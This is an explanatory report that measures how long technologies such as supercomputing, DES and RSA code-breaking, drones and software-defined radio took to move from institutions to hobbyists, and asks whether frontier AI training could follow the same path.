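# How fast powerful technologies have moved from institutions to individuals, and whether frontier AI training could follow

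## What does it mean for a technology to reach individuals, and how is the delay measured?

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention from the people who first have it to everybody else. In the most familiar account, governments and armed forces get a powerful technology first, then companies, then private individuals. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Power to the people* (2025), gives electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS as examples. He argues that this happens because a new technology tends to be scarce and expensive, and only specialists can operate it in its early years.

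The list is rough as history. The Wright brothers, for example, who made the first powered aeroplane flight in 1903, were bicycle makers who funded their own work. But the pattern holds often enough to be worth measuring, which requires dates that the list doesn't give.

Karpathy's main point is that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reversed the usual order in which technologies reach institutions before individuals. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when the essay appeared, many of them paying nothing. A language model has passable knowledge of many fields. This makes a company only a little better at things it could already do, because it already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, but it lets a private person, who is expert in one field at most, attempt things that were out of reach. Old software, security rules and inertia also slow large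 organisations down. Karpathy expected this equality to last only as long as extra money could not buy a much better model. He wrote that it could not in early 2025, when "Bill Gates talks to GPT 4o just like you do."

Whether this is a reversal depends on what counts as reaching people. Those 400 million users had very early access to a model that a company had trained, but almost none of them could have paid to train one themselves. A measure of the delay therefore has to specify the capability, the price, and whether the person uses the technology or makes it.

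### Institutional date, hobbyist date and lag

The institutional date of a capability is the year in which a government, company or large laboratory first demonstrated it. The hobbyist date is the year in which a private person could first have the same capability for the hobbyist price, which is about $5,000 in 2026 dollars for all the equipment one person needs. The lag is the hobbyist date minus the institutional date.

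The delay is easy to measure for computing speed, because the same test has been run on machines of every size. In June 1993 a CM-5 supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, performed 59.7 billion operations a second and topped the first list from TOP500, a project that ranks the world's fastest computers. Meuer and Gietl's *Supercomputers* gives 70 billion for a powerful notebook computer on the same test at the beginning of 2012. The notebook very likely cost less than $5,000 in today's money, and if so, the lag was about nineteen years. That estimate could be off by a year or two. Some laboratory may have reached the CM-5's speed shortly before the ranking began, and notebooks were improving sixfold every four years, so a powerful one probably passed the CM-5 some months before 2012.

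The $5,000 limit is a judgement about what a keen amateur might spend, and moving it can change the answer a lot. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If a capability gets cheaper at a steady rate, then

lag = halving time × log₂(starting price ÷ price limit).

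A machine that costs $5 million at its institutional date and halves in price every two years would need about ten halvings, or twenty years, to reach a limit of $5,000. With a limit of $50,000, the lag would be about thirteen years. At this rate of decline, raising the limit tenfold shortens the lag by between six and seven years for any machine that starts above the higher limit.

That holds only for steady declines. Here are three invented price histories, with the lag each would give:

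| Price history | Lag at $5,000 | Lag at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, halving every two years | 20 years | 13 years |
| $5 million for 15 years, then $2,000 once a mass-produced part appears | 15 years | 15 years |
| $20,000 throughout | never arrives | 0 years |

A lag that barely changes when the limit changes points to a sudden event. If changing the limit moves the result from no lag to the technology never reaching individuals, the result depends mostly on the choice of limit.

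Some people measure the delay by uptake rather than price. The blog synthesis.cc (2011) takes up an argument from a 1997 *Forbes* article that a technology's uptake is more informative than its cost, and uses "diffusion lag" for the time between a technology's introduction and its widespread adoption. Economists who study diffusion mostly measure uptake too, comparing how heavily different countries use a technology. Uptake is the better measure for studying how a technology changed ordinary life, but it is a poor guide to what a determined individual could do, since it also depends on how many people want the technology. If the concern is misuse, a capability within reach of a few thousand people matters even if hardly anyone else buys it.

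### Lag and frontier gap

By the time the notebook matched the CM-5, the best computer of 1993, laboratories had much faster machines. The fastest in June 2012 was Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Meuer and Gietl list at 16.32 million billion operations a second, about 230,000 times the notebook's speed. That ratio is the frontier gap, which is how far individuals are behind the best that institutions can do at the same moment.

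The speed at which the frontier advances determines how large a gap a given lag produces. The top machine's speed doubled about eighteen times between 1993 and 2012, nearly once a year, so a person nineteen years behind was about eighteen doublings behind. If the top speed had doubled only once a decade, the same lag would have left a gap of less than four times. A long lag can even end with no gap if the institutions stop improving. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. There was little left to gain, so anyone who got there later was level with the leaders.

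For AI, the same paper separates two effects of cheaper computing and better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which also benefits the largest spenders. Even if everyone's budget stayed fixed, the leaders would stay ahead while individuals reached old levels of performance, and in practice the leaders' budgets grew. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. GPT-4, in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3.

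Which measure matters depends on the question. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". The lag matters for fixed-capability targets, because a level of skill that is enough to help a novice attack a power grid is still enough after better models exist. Toner calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", the time a society has to prepare before the capability is widely available. One objection is that defenders with the newest models could always beat attackers with older ones, which would make the frontier gap the more important measure. Toner accepts this in part, as one element of a defence. The gap is certainly decisive in direct contests, such as the financial trading and litigation that Pilz and colleagues mention, where a small edge over an opponent can be worth a great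 deal and last decade's best system is worth very little.

### Using, making and renting

A technology can reach individuals as users, who operate a finished product, or as makers, who produce it themselves. Anyone with a phone uses GPS, but no private individual has launched a set of navigation satellites. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction for AI, separating wider use from wider participation in development, and both from sharing AI's profits and governance. Its example of wider use is the 3D printer, which became much easier for the public to buy, build and operate in the early 2010s. Someone who owns a 3D printer is a user of printers but a maker of plastic parts, so whether a person counts as a user or a maker depends on which product is meant.

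AI also has in-between cases. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a technique for copying an artistic style but withheld the code, citing possible misuse. Eleven days later, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released for anyone to download. That person did make something, but a company made the underlying model, which was the expensive part, so it would be wrong to count the episode as an individual making an image generator.

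People can use AI models they could not make themselves in two main ways. A company can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, which lets it charge users, monitor use and refuse requests. Or it can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, but it cannot take them back afterward.

People have rented computer time since at least the 1960s, when time-sharing systems let many users at separate terminals share one central computer. In a talk summarised in Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?*, Karpathy compares today's language models to that arrangement. Renting can let people use equipment many years before they can afford to own it, since $5,000 may pay for many hours on a machine worth a hundred times as much. But the owner can raise the price or close the account. This report therefore counts rented access as use,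 and sets the hobbyist date at the point when a person can own the equipment. Renting helps little with a job that needs an enormous number of machine-hours, since the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 was already based on cloud rental prices.

### What training a frontier model at home would mean

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training creates the model by repeatedly adjusting those parameters on examples. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, done mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). Each arithmetic step is called an operation, or FLOP. Training runs are measured in total operations, and chips in operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to a summary of the *International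 AI Safety Report 2026* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The 2012 notebook, at its tested speed, would have needed about 45 million years to perform that many.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Open weights shorten the delay before individuals can run a model, but they don't change the cost of training one. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, found that a single top gaming card could run models matching the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, though nobody was training such models on one card.

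"Frontier" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. Some definitions also consider whether a model could endanger the public, and some critics regard the term as hype. This report uses the most common definition, which companies and governments adopted at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can leave the class without changing, as more capable models appear.

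Home-scale training means training on what a household can buy and plug in, which is one to ten top gaming graphics cards running for up to a year. At 2026 prices, one card costs about the hobbyist price and ten cost about ten times as much. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* puts one of Nvidia's best gaming cards at about two and a half times its $2,000 launch price, so ten cost over $50,000, not including a computer to put them in. A complete computer can be cheaper than the card alone. Windows Central (2026) found an HP desktop with the same card for $4,390 and attributed the high prices to a shortage of memory chips. Because hardware prices sometimes rise, a capability can go back above the hobbyist price after its hobbyist date.

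The question of whether frontier training will reach households can mean two things. One is whether a household will some day train a model as good as the best of December 2026. That capability is fixed, so the question is how long the lag will be. The other is whether a household in, say, 2036 will train a model as good as the best of 2036, which requires the frontier gap to close. A household could achieve the first and still be nowhere near the frontier. The frontier is also moving quickly, judging by spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The two goals would become the same only if AI reached a ceiling, as digit reading did.

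### Four influences on the lag

Karpathy's three early barriers (cost, scarcity and expertise) are a reasonable starting list of what determines the length of a lag, but the law also belongs on it. The four influences to test are therefore falling prices, the availability of parts, legal rules and the skill required.

Price decline works through the formula above. It is the easiest factor to project forward, but the projections may mislead because the availability of parts can matter more. A component bottleneck is a part or material that a capability requires and that individuals cannot easily get. While the bottleneck lasts, the capability stays out of their reach even if everything else gets cheaper. In other cases, manufacturers make millions of a part for another market and hobbyists can buy it cheaply, as happened with gaming cards and AI.

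Rules such as patents, licences, export controls and bans can delay individuals, but how much probably depends on how much equipment the capability needs. Toner thinks American export controls on AI chips are useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" but much more realistic against the clusters that train frontier models, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

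Skill is the hardest of the four to put a date on, because people learn much of it by practice and cannot easily pass it on in writing. Pilz and colleagues warn that plenty of computing power does not guarantee a capable model, since large training runs are difficult to engineer. Developers also publish less than they used to. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues judge that such advances now spread mainly when employees change companies.

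## How long did computing power take to get from government laboratories to the desk?

Computing is the best place to study falling prices because records of computers' cost and speed go back to the 1940s. The usual starting point is ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable electronic computer, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished for the US Army in 1945. Britain had its Colossus machines running by 1944, but they were built to break one German cipher, and the government kept them secret until the 1970s.

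ENIAC cost about $490,000, a little over $8 million in 2026 dollars. According to Lynch and Lynch's *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, it had 18,000 valves, filled a large room and drew 140 kilowatts. It could add about 5,000 ten-digit numbers a second.

### From ENIAC to a $439 kit

For about the next twenty years, computers did not get much cheaper. The buyers were governments and large companies, and manufacturers sold them faster machines at similar or higher prices. UNIVAC I, which ENIAC's designers sold first to the US Census Bureau, eventually cost more than $1 million. The first computer that many laboratories and small firms could afford was the PDP-8, a cabinet-sized machine that the Digital Equipment Corporation launched in 1965.

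| Machine | Year | Price then | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | about $490,000 | over $8 million |
| UNIVAC I (later units) | 1950s | about $1.25 million | about $15 million |
| PDP-8 | 1965 | about $18,000 | about $190,000 |
| Altair 8800 kit | 1975 | $439 | about $2,700 |

MITS, a small electronics firm in Albuquerque, made the Altair, which appeared on the cover of *Popular Electronics* in January 1975. It sold about 25,000 of them. By a rough count of its processor's instructions, an Altair could do several thousand ten-digit additions a second, about as many as ENIAC. Its standard 256 bytes of memory were also comparable to ENIAC's main working store, which held 200 decimal digits. Computing power like ENIAC's therefore took about thirty years to reach individuals.

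That date depends on what a person needs to use a computer. The basic Altair had no keyboard or screen, so its owner entered programs by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights. A terminal cost more than the kit. A keyboard, a screen and a way to save programs were not available for less than the hobbyist price until 1977, when the TRS-80 went on sale for $600, or about $3,300 in 2026 dollars. Using that date makes the lag 32 years.

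The microprocessor caused the sudden drop at the end of the table. In earlier computers the processor, the part that carries out instructions, consisted of hundreds of chips or thousands of transistors, which workers had to mount, wire and test. In 1971 Intel put a whole processor on one chip, the 4004, which it had designed for a Japanese calculator company. Designing a chip is expensive, but each extra copy costs little, so the price can fall a long way if the chip sells in large numbers. Intel listed the Altair's processor, the 8080, at $360 each, but MITS reportedly paid about $75 by ordering in bulk. At the list price, the processor alone would have cost four-fifths of the kit's $439 price.

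Hobbyists almost got an ENIAC-class computer without the microprocessor. In 1971 an American engineer began selling the Kenbak-1, a computer made of ordinary small chips, for $750, or about $6,000 in 2026 dollars. But it ran fewer than 1,000 instructions a second, well short of ENIAC, and only about fifty people or schools bought one. Even without the microprocessor, cheaper small chips would probably have brought an ENIAC-class machine under the hobbyist price a few years later. The Altair's buyers did not make its processor themselves, and almost no hobbyist can make one even now.

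### The 1950 weather forecasts on a phone

In 1950 the meteorologists Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft, with the mathematician John von Neumann, used ENIAC to make the first computer weather forecasts. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer and divided their map into a grid of 19 by 16 points, 736 kilometres apart. The program calculated how the air pressure pattern would change over the next day, one hour at a time. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather.

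Lynch and Lynch repeated one of these forecasts in 2008 on a Nokia 6300, an ordinary mobile phone, following the original method exactly. The main calculation took less than a second. Comparing the two times exaggerates the difference in computing speed, because the 24 hours on ENIAC included the time people spent reading, punching and sorting cards, while the phone's time covers only the calculation.

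The ENIAC method needs perhaps half a million multiplications for a one-day forecast, which a hobbyist's 1977 home computer with extra memory could probably have finished in a few hours. The lag was therefore probably about 27 years, rather than the 58 between ENIAC and the phone. By the time of the phone, ordinary devices were far more powerful than ENIAC.

The paper also compares the phone with the CRAY-1, a supercomputer first delivered to a customer in 1976. Lynch and Lynch estimate the phone's top speed at 237 million operations a second, against about 250 million for the CRAY-1. They calculated the phone's speed from its clock rate and assumed that every instruction completes one operation, so real programs would run slower. The phone draws 1.5 watts, compared with about 115,000 for the CRAY-1. Desktop computers had a similar top speed by the late 1990s, so the lag for the CRAY-1 was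 a little over twenty years.

### One trillion operations a second

ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, was the first computer to perform a trillion operations a second. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its measured speed as 1.068 trillion. It was part of a US Department of Energy programme for defence computing and contained more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, a type Intel also sold for office computers. It cost about $50 million, or roughly $100 million in 2026 dollars. In June 2008, about two years after Sandia shut it down following nine years of use, AMD launched the Radeon HD 4850, a $199 gaming card that could also perform a trillion operations a second. By that comparison, the lag was eleven years.

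The card's operations were less precise, however. Computers store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits, and round off the rest. ASCI Red set its record with 64-bit numbers, which keep about sixteen decimal digits, while the card reached a trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. Rounding errors can build up over the billions of steps in a physical simulation, so the difference matters to a weapons laboratory. Video games and most AI training do not need the extra digits. With 64-bit numbers, the card could do only about 200 billion operations a second. Single gaming cards passed a trillion at that precision by 2013, when Nvidia sold one for $999, so the lag was about sixteen years.

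The two speeds are also not directly comparable, because the card's is a theoretical maximum and ASCI Red's was measured by solving a large set of equations. The card had half a gigabyte of memory and ASCI Red had about 600 gigabytes, so most of the problems Sandia bought the machine for would not have fit on the card. A home computer that matched ASCI Red in both speed and memory probably cost more than $5,000 until about 2020. If memory counts as part of the capability, the lag was about 23 years, twice the headline figure.

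### The lag when prices fall steadily

The formula for steady price falls also works from annual prices instead of a halving time. If the price drops by the same factor every year (the yearly fall), then after *t* years it is the starting price divided by that factor *t* times over. Setting this equal to the hobbyist price and taking logarithms gives:

lag = log(starting price ÷ hobbyist price) ÷ log(yearly fall)

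Suppose a machine costs $50 million and its price halves every two years. To reach $5,000, it has to become 10,000 times cheaper, which takes a little more than thirteen halvings, or about 27 years.

The lag depends much more on how fast the price halves than on the starting price. If the machine actually cost $100 million, the lag would be only two years longer, but if the price halved once every three years, the lag would be 40 years. The rate has varied a lot. From ENIAC to the Altair, the price of roughly the same computing power halved about every two and a half years on average, although most of the fall came at the end of that period.

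For ASCI Red, the formula with a two-year halving time predicts that a hobbyist could match the machine in about 2026, once inflation is included. Hobbyists could actually do so in 2008, 2013 or about 2020, depending on how much of the machine has to be matched. The price of arithmetic fell much faster than the formula implies because millions of people were buying graphics cards to play games. Memory did not get the same boost, and the date that includes it, about 2020, is the closest to the prediction.

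### Machines to break DES

Code-breaking avoids most of these arguments about what counts as the same capability. A secret key is either found or not, and a key from 1977 takes as many guesses to find today as it did then.

In that year the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks and other companies used for decades. It scrambles a message with a 56-bit key, and the simplest attack is to try all of the roughly 72 million billion possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that an agency could build a machine to do this for $20 million, using a million special chips that each tested a million keys a second. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued DES, thought such a machine much less practical.

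In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a test encryption key in 56 hours. COPACOBANA, a machine from the universities of Bochum and Kiel in Germany, followed in 2006. It cost about $10,000 and used 120 reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy.

| Machine | Price then | In 2026 dollars | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
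| Diffie and Hellman's estimate, 1977 | $20 million | about $110 million | 20 hours |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 | under $250,000 | about $500,000 | 9 days |
| COPACOBANA, 2006 | about $10,000 | about $16,000 | 17 days |

On average a search succeeds halfway through, so the typical time is half the figure in the last column. Because the machines ran at different speeds, a fair comparison multiplies each one's price by its search time. By that measure, the cost of a search fell about sixteenfold between 1998 and 2006, halving every two years. Between 1977 and 1998 it fell only about nineteenfold, halving every five years. Chips improved much faster than that, so the 1977 estimate was probably too low. Diffie and Hellman assumed mass-produced chips at about $10 each, while the Foundation had to pay for the design of a single machine.

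COPACOBANA still cost about three times the hobbyist price. If its price had halved every two years, hobbyists could have afforded it in about 2010. Gaming cards had certainly caught up by 2017, when one top card could try every key in about a month and two could match COPACOBANA. Taking 1998 as the institutional date, the lag was between 12 and 19 years. It may have been longer, since an intelligence agency that built such a machine earlier would not have announced it.

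### Factoring RSA keys

RSA is a different kind of encryption, in which one key is public. The public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can decrypt the messages. In 1991, the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such numbers and offered prizes for factoring them (Hall, 2026, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Most are named after their length in decimal digits, so the 512-bit number is called RSA-155. Many real keys in the 1990s were also 512 bits long.

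In 1999 an academic consortium led by the Dutch research institute CWI factored RSA-155, a 512-bit number, using about 300 ordinary computers over several months and a Cray supercomputer for one step. Ten years later Benjamin Moody, a calculator enthusiast, factored a 512-bit key on one home computer in 73 days. Texas Instruments used the key to sign the operating system of its TI-83 Plus calculator, so factoring it let owners install their own operating systems. In 2015 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania factored 512-bit keys on rented Amazon computers in about four hours, for about $75 each.

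The lag was therefore ten years at most, and it may have been a few years shorter, since Moody's computer cost far less than $5,000. The formula gives a longer delay. Three hundred office computers were worth perhaps $1 million in 1999, or $2 million in 2026 dollars, and a price that halved every two years would have taken about 17 years to fall from there to $5,000. Software probably accounts for much of the difference. By 2009 hobbyists had good free programs for the number field sieve, the best method for numbers this large.

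The choice of method can matter more than many years of hardware improvements. In July 2026 a team at Paderborn University factored RSA-155 again with the university's program *cuda-mpqs*, which runs entirely on graphics chips. The job took about 700 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $2,500 at around $3.50 an hour. That is more than twenty times the 2015 cost, even after inflation. The program uses the quadratic sieve, an older method poorly suited to numbers of this size.

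### The records of September 2026

Progress on larger numbers was slow until 2026. In 2020 an academic team factored the 829-bit RSA-250 using about 2,700 core-years of computing, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) concluded that factoring a 1024-bit key would still cost many millions of dollars.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the team that factored RSA-250, the 2020 record, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing, or around 8,000 core-years. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical write-up, reports that it took about 4,900 GPU-days, or a little over thirteen years on one GPU. By these figures, each GPU did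 the work of roughly 600 processor cores.

Lu took CADO-NFS, a free program for an existing algorithm called the number field sieve, and moved its heaviest steps onto GPUs with the help of Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The agents wrote and optimised code, tuned settings and organised the runs. Lu estimates that this made the longest step, sieving, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version. Sieving took 3,813 of the GPU-days. It collects billions of numerical relationships, which the program then combines into a huge table of equations whose solution gives the two primes.

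Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored a larger number, the 896-bit RSA-896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists the factors and reports finding them with Claude, the company's AI model. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the job at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so about 1,100 GPUs were running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that they were otherwise idle company machines.

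Some old websites and devices still use 1024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the number field sieve's running time, factoring such a key takes about thirty times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. That would cost nearly $30 million at the prices Lu used. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, have since found a cheaper way to factor these keys. The 2048-bit keys in common use are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same running-time formula.

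Lu and Weis were individuals, but neither result was a hobbyist's, because their employers owned the equipment. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000, more than eighty times the hobbyist price, and that covers only rental. A single GPU would have needed about thirty years to factor RSA-896.

Memory is also a problem. Lu's table of equations had 98.4 billion non-zero entries, which take up almost 400 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. The sieving would suit a home computer better, because it splits into independent pieces. In Paderborn's tests on a much smaller number, a mid-priced gaming card ran at 60% of the speed of a data-centre GPU.

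AI agents reduced the number of people needed. A team of specialists set the 2020 record, and in 2026 one engineer with agents could adapt and run the software. This lowers the skill required but not the cost of the hardware.

The price formula gives a rough date for when factoring RSA-260 could become a hobby. Finishing in a year would take about thirteen GPUs, which would cost around $67,000 at $5,000 each. That is between three and four halvings above the hobbyist price, so the date would be about 2034. Finishing in two weeks, as Lu did, would take about 350 GPUs and push the date to the early 2040s. Both estimates leave out the computers to hold the cards and the memory for the final step. They also assume that prices halve every two years, but the price of top gaming cards has been rising in 2026.

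## When did a cheap mass-produced part put a technology within reach?

The Altair's microprocessor descended from a chip for desk calculators. Drones and software-defined radio similarly reached hobbyists after factories began making a key part of each by the million for other customers.

### Why a part for one market gets cheap for another

Like the microprocessor, most electronic parts cost a lot to design and little to copy. If the manufacturer spreads the one-off cost evenly over its sales, then

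price per part ≈ one-off cost ÷ number sold + cost of each copy.

Suppose a sensor costs $20 million to develop and $1 to make. If an air force buys 2,000 of them, each has to sell for about $10,000 to cover these costs. If phone makers buy 100 million, the price can fall to about $1.20. Hobbyists can then buy the sensor for little more than phone makers pay, even though a few thousand hobbyists could never have paid the $20 million themselves.

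A cheap part puts a technology within reach only if it does its new job well enough. A phone's motion sensor, for example, is far less accurate than an aircraft instrument, so software has to correct its errors. Somebody also has to work out how to use the part for a purpose its manufacturer did not intend.

### Drones

The capability measured here is flying an unmanned aircraft along a GPS route while it sends live video to its operator. The Predator, which General Atomics built for the US military and first flew in 1994, could do this. It could also stay in the air for a day and fly hundreds of kilometres from its base, which no $5,000 hobby aircraft can do, so the lag below covers only GPS route-following and live video.

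To fly itself, an aircraft needs gyroscopes to measure how fast it is turning, accelerometers to help work out which way is down, a GPS receiver for its position, and a small computer that adjusts the controls many times a second. In the 1990s, military aircraft did these jobs with precision instruments that cost thousands of dollars or more. Microsoft points out in a blog post on hobby drones that an average smartphone contains the same set of sensors. According to DroneLife (2015), parts of this kind had once cost hundreds of dollars each.

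| What the buyer got | Year | Price then | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Predators with ground station | 1997 | about $40 million | about $80 million |
| One Raven, a hand-launched US Army drone | mid-2000s | about $35,000 | about $60,000 |
| Miniature commercial autopilot, no aircraft | mid-2000s | about $5,000 | over $8,000 |
| Hobby autopilot, no aircraft | 2013 | $129 | about $180 |
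| DJI Phantom, ready to fly | 2013 | $679 | about $960 |

The $129 autopilot reported by Robohub came from DIY Drones, an online community that Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, founded in 2007 after building an autopilot out of Lego. Anderson credits the phone industry for the fall in prices. Discover's *Will Amateur-Controlled Drones Take Over the Skies?* summarises the argument that phones and drones use the same sensors, optics, batteries and processors, so drones improve at the phone industry's pace. Isegoria's *A drone is simply a smartphone with wings* (2023) quotes figures from a book by the journalist David Hambling, in which smartphone shipments rise from zero in 2006 to more than a billion in 2013. The 2006 figure is too low, since BlackBerrys were already common, but shipments did grow rapidly.

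The dates fit game consoles as the source of cheap gyroscopes at least as well as they fit phones. The first iPhone with a gyroscope came out in June 2010. A year earlier, Nintendo had begun selling a $20 add-on for its Wii controller that contained gyroscopes, and hobbyists took it apart to build flight controllers. One of their projects, MultiWii, is named after the Wii.

Cheap gyroscopes mattered most for quadcopters, which tip over almost at once unless a computer keeps correcting them. Model aeroplanes are more stable, and the first version of ArduPilot, a free autopilot that DIY Drones members released in 2009, kept them level with infrared sensors that compared the warm ground with the cold sky. In 2010 ArduPilot's developers added support for quadcopters, and the French company Parrot launched the AR.Drone, a $299 quadcopter that sent video to a phone but had no GPS.

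The Chinese company DJI released the Phantom drone in January 2013. It used GPS to hover in place and fly home if it lost contact with its operator. Buyers attached their own cameras, but a $1,199 version with a built-in camera and live video followed later that year. Anderson said in an interview with 21st Century Tech's *Eight 21st Century Emerging Technologies* that prices had started at $1,500, reached $500 and would soon fall to $50.

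A hobbyist willing to assemble an aircraft from parts could therefore have had the capability in about 2009, for well under $5,000. The lag was about 15 years for builders and 19 for buyers of finished drones.

### Software-defined radio

An ordinary radio has circuits built for particular kinds of signal. In a software-defined radio, a converter measures the incoming signal millions of times a second, and a program does the filtering and decoding. The same hardware can handle other kinds of signal by running a different program.

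The US military wanted such a machine because its services used incompatible radios. SPEAKeasy, a Pentagon programme of the early 1990s, aimed to imitate more than ten military radios with one machine, at frequencies from 2 megahertz to 2 gigahertz. Its engineers demonstrated a prototype in 1994, but it needed a large set of specialised signal processors, which cost far more than a private buyer could afford.

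GNU Radio, a free collection of signal-processing programs, started in 2001 with code from a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then an ordinary PC could do much of the processing, but it still needed hardware to turn radio waves into numbers. From about 2005 the American engineer Matt Ettus sold a board called the USRP that did this for about $700, with extra boards for different frequency bands. The USRP and several of these extra boards together cost less than the hobbyist price, so the lag for software-defined radio was about eleven years.

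In early 2012 Antti Palosaari, a Finnish programmer working on Linux support for USB television receivers, found that a common chip in them could send the computer raw radio measurements instead of decoded television. The chip had this mode so that software on the computer could play FM radio. Within weeks, volunteers from Osmocom, a free-software group, had written a program that turned a $20 television dongle into a general-purpose radio receiver.

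The dongle does much less than SPEAKeasy did. It cannot transmit, it covers only about two megahertz at a time, and its measurements are coarse. But it could pick up aircraft positions and weather satellite pictures for about one thirty-fifth of the price of Ettus's USRP, and it probably brought far more people into software radio than the USRP had. Hobbyists who also wanted to transmit could buy the $300 HackRF One from 2014.

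Supply depended on the television business. Elonics, the Scottish maker of the tuner chip in the most sought-after dongles, went out of business at about the time hobbyists discovered them, and the remaining stock became scarce and expensive. Hobbyists switched to dongles with another company's tuner. Demand for the same parts in a bigger market can also put buyers at a disadvantage, as with graphics cards in 2026.

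### How much did the parts explain?

The lag for drones depends on the price limit, whereas it would be about the same at any reasonable limit if one cheap part had suddenly made them affordable. With $50,000, a person could probably have built a self-flying camera plane by about 2002, when companies such as MicroPilot in Canada were selling miniature autopilots. That is a lag of about eight years, compared with 15 at the $5,000 limit. The difference is close to what a price that halves every two years would produce.

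Even those early autopilots, however, benefited from mass production for another industry. They used small silicon sensors of a type that carmakers bought in large numbers, for example to trigger airbags. Cars, then game consoles, then phones made the parts cheaper, and these separate drops look like a steady decline when the dates compared are far apart. If the price had halved every two years, the $5,000 autopilot of the mid-2000s would have reached the 2013 hobby price in about 2016. By this rough calculation, consoles and phones brought cheap consumer drones forward by about three years, but had less effect on when a determined hobbyist could have one.

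Hobby communities and free software may have mattered as much as the cheap parts. The Linux Foundation, which has an interest in the answer because it hosts a shared drone software project, lists cheap phone components alongside maker communities exchanging ideas and open designs. The InformationWeek article *Chris Anderson* describes how Anderson met Jordi Muñoz, a young man from Tijuana, through the hobby. They began with kits and ended up with a company, 3D Robotics, and three factories.

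In both cases, free software came before cheap parts. Paparazzi, a free autopilot project in France, began in 2003, and GNU Radio was eleven years old when Palosaari made the dongle discovery. Neither reached a large public before cheap parts arrived. This is partial evidence that free software could not spread these technologies widely until the hardware was cheap.

The dongle is good evidence that a cheap part is not always enough by itself. People had been buying these receivers to watch television for several years before anyone used one as a general radio. That changed because a volunteer examined the chip closely and others already had software that could use its output. No company was planning to sell a $20 general radio.

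Volunteer communities seem to have mattered less for finished drones. Parrot and DJI wrote their own flight software, and Parrot was selling a stable quadcopter a year after the first ArduPilot board. 3D Robotics had the larger volunteer community, but it stopped making consumer drones in 2016 because it could not match DJI's prices. Hobbyists probably gained a few years' head start on finished products, which the companies would have sold anyway.

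Governments also paid for some of the groundwork. Robohub reported that Marc Raibert, the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told an event that smartphone buyers and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were both helping to bring military-grade technology to robotics at toy prices.

### What happens when the supply stops

Hobbyists who build their own drones still depend on chips, motors and batteries that others make. Since 2024, US policy has made those parts hard to import.

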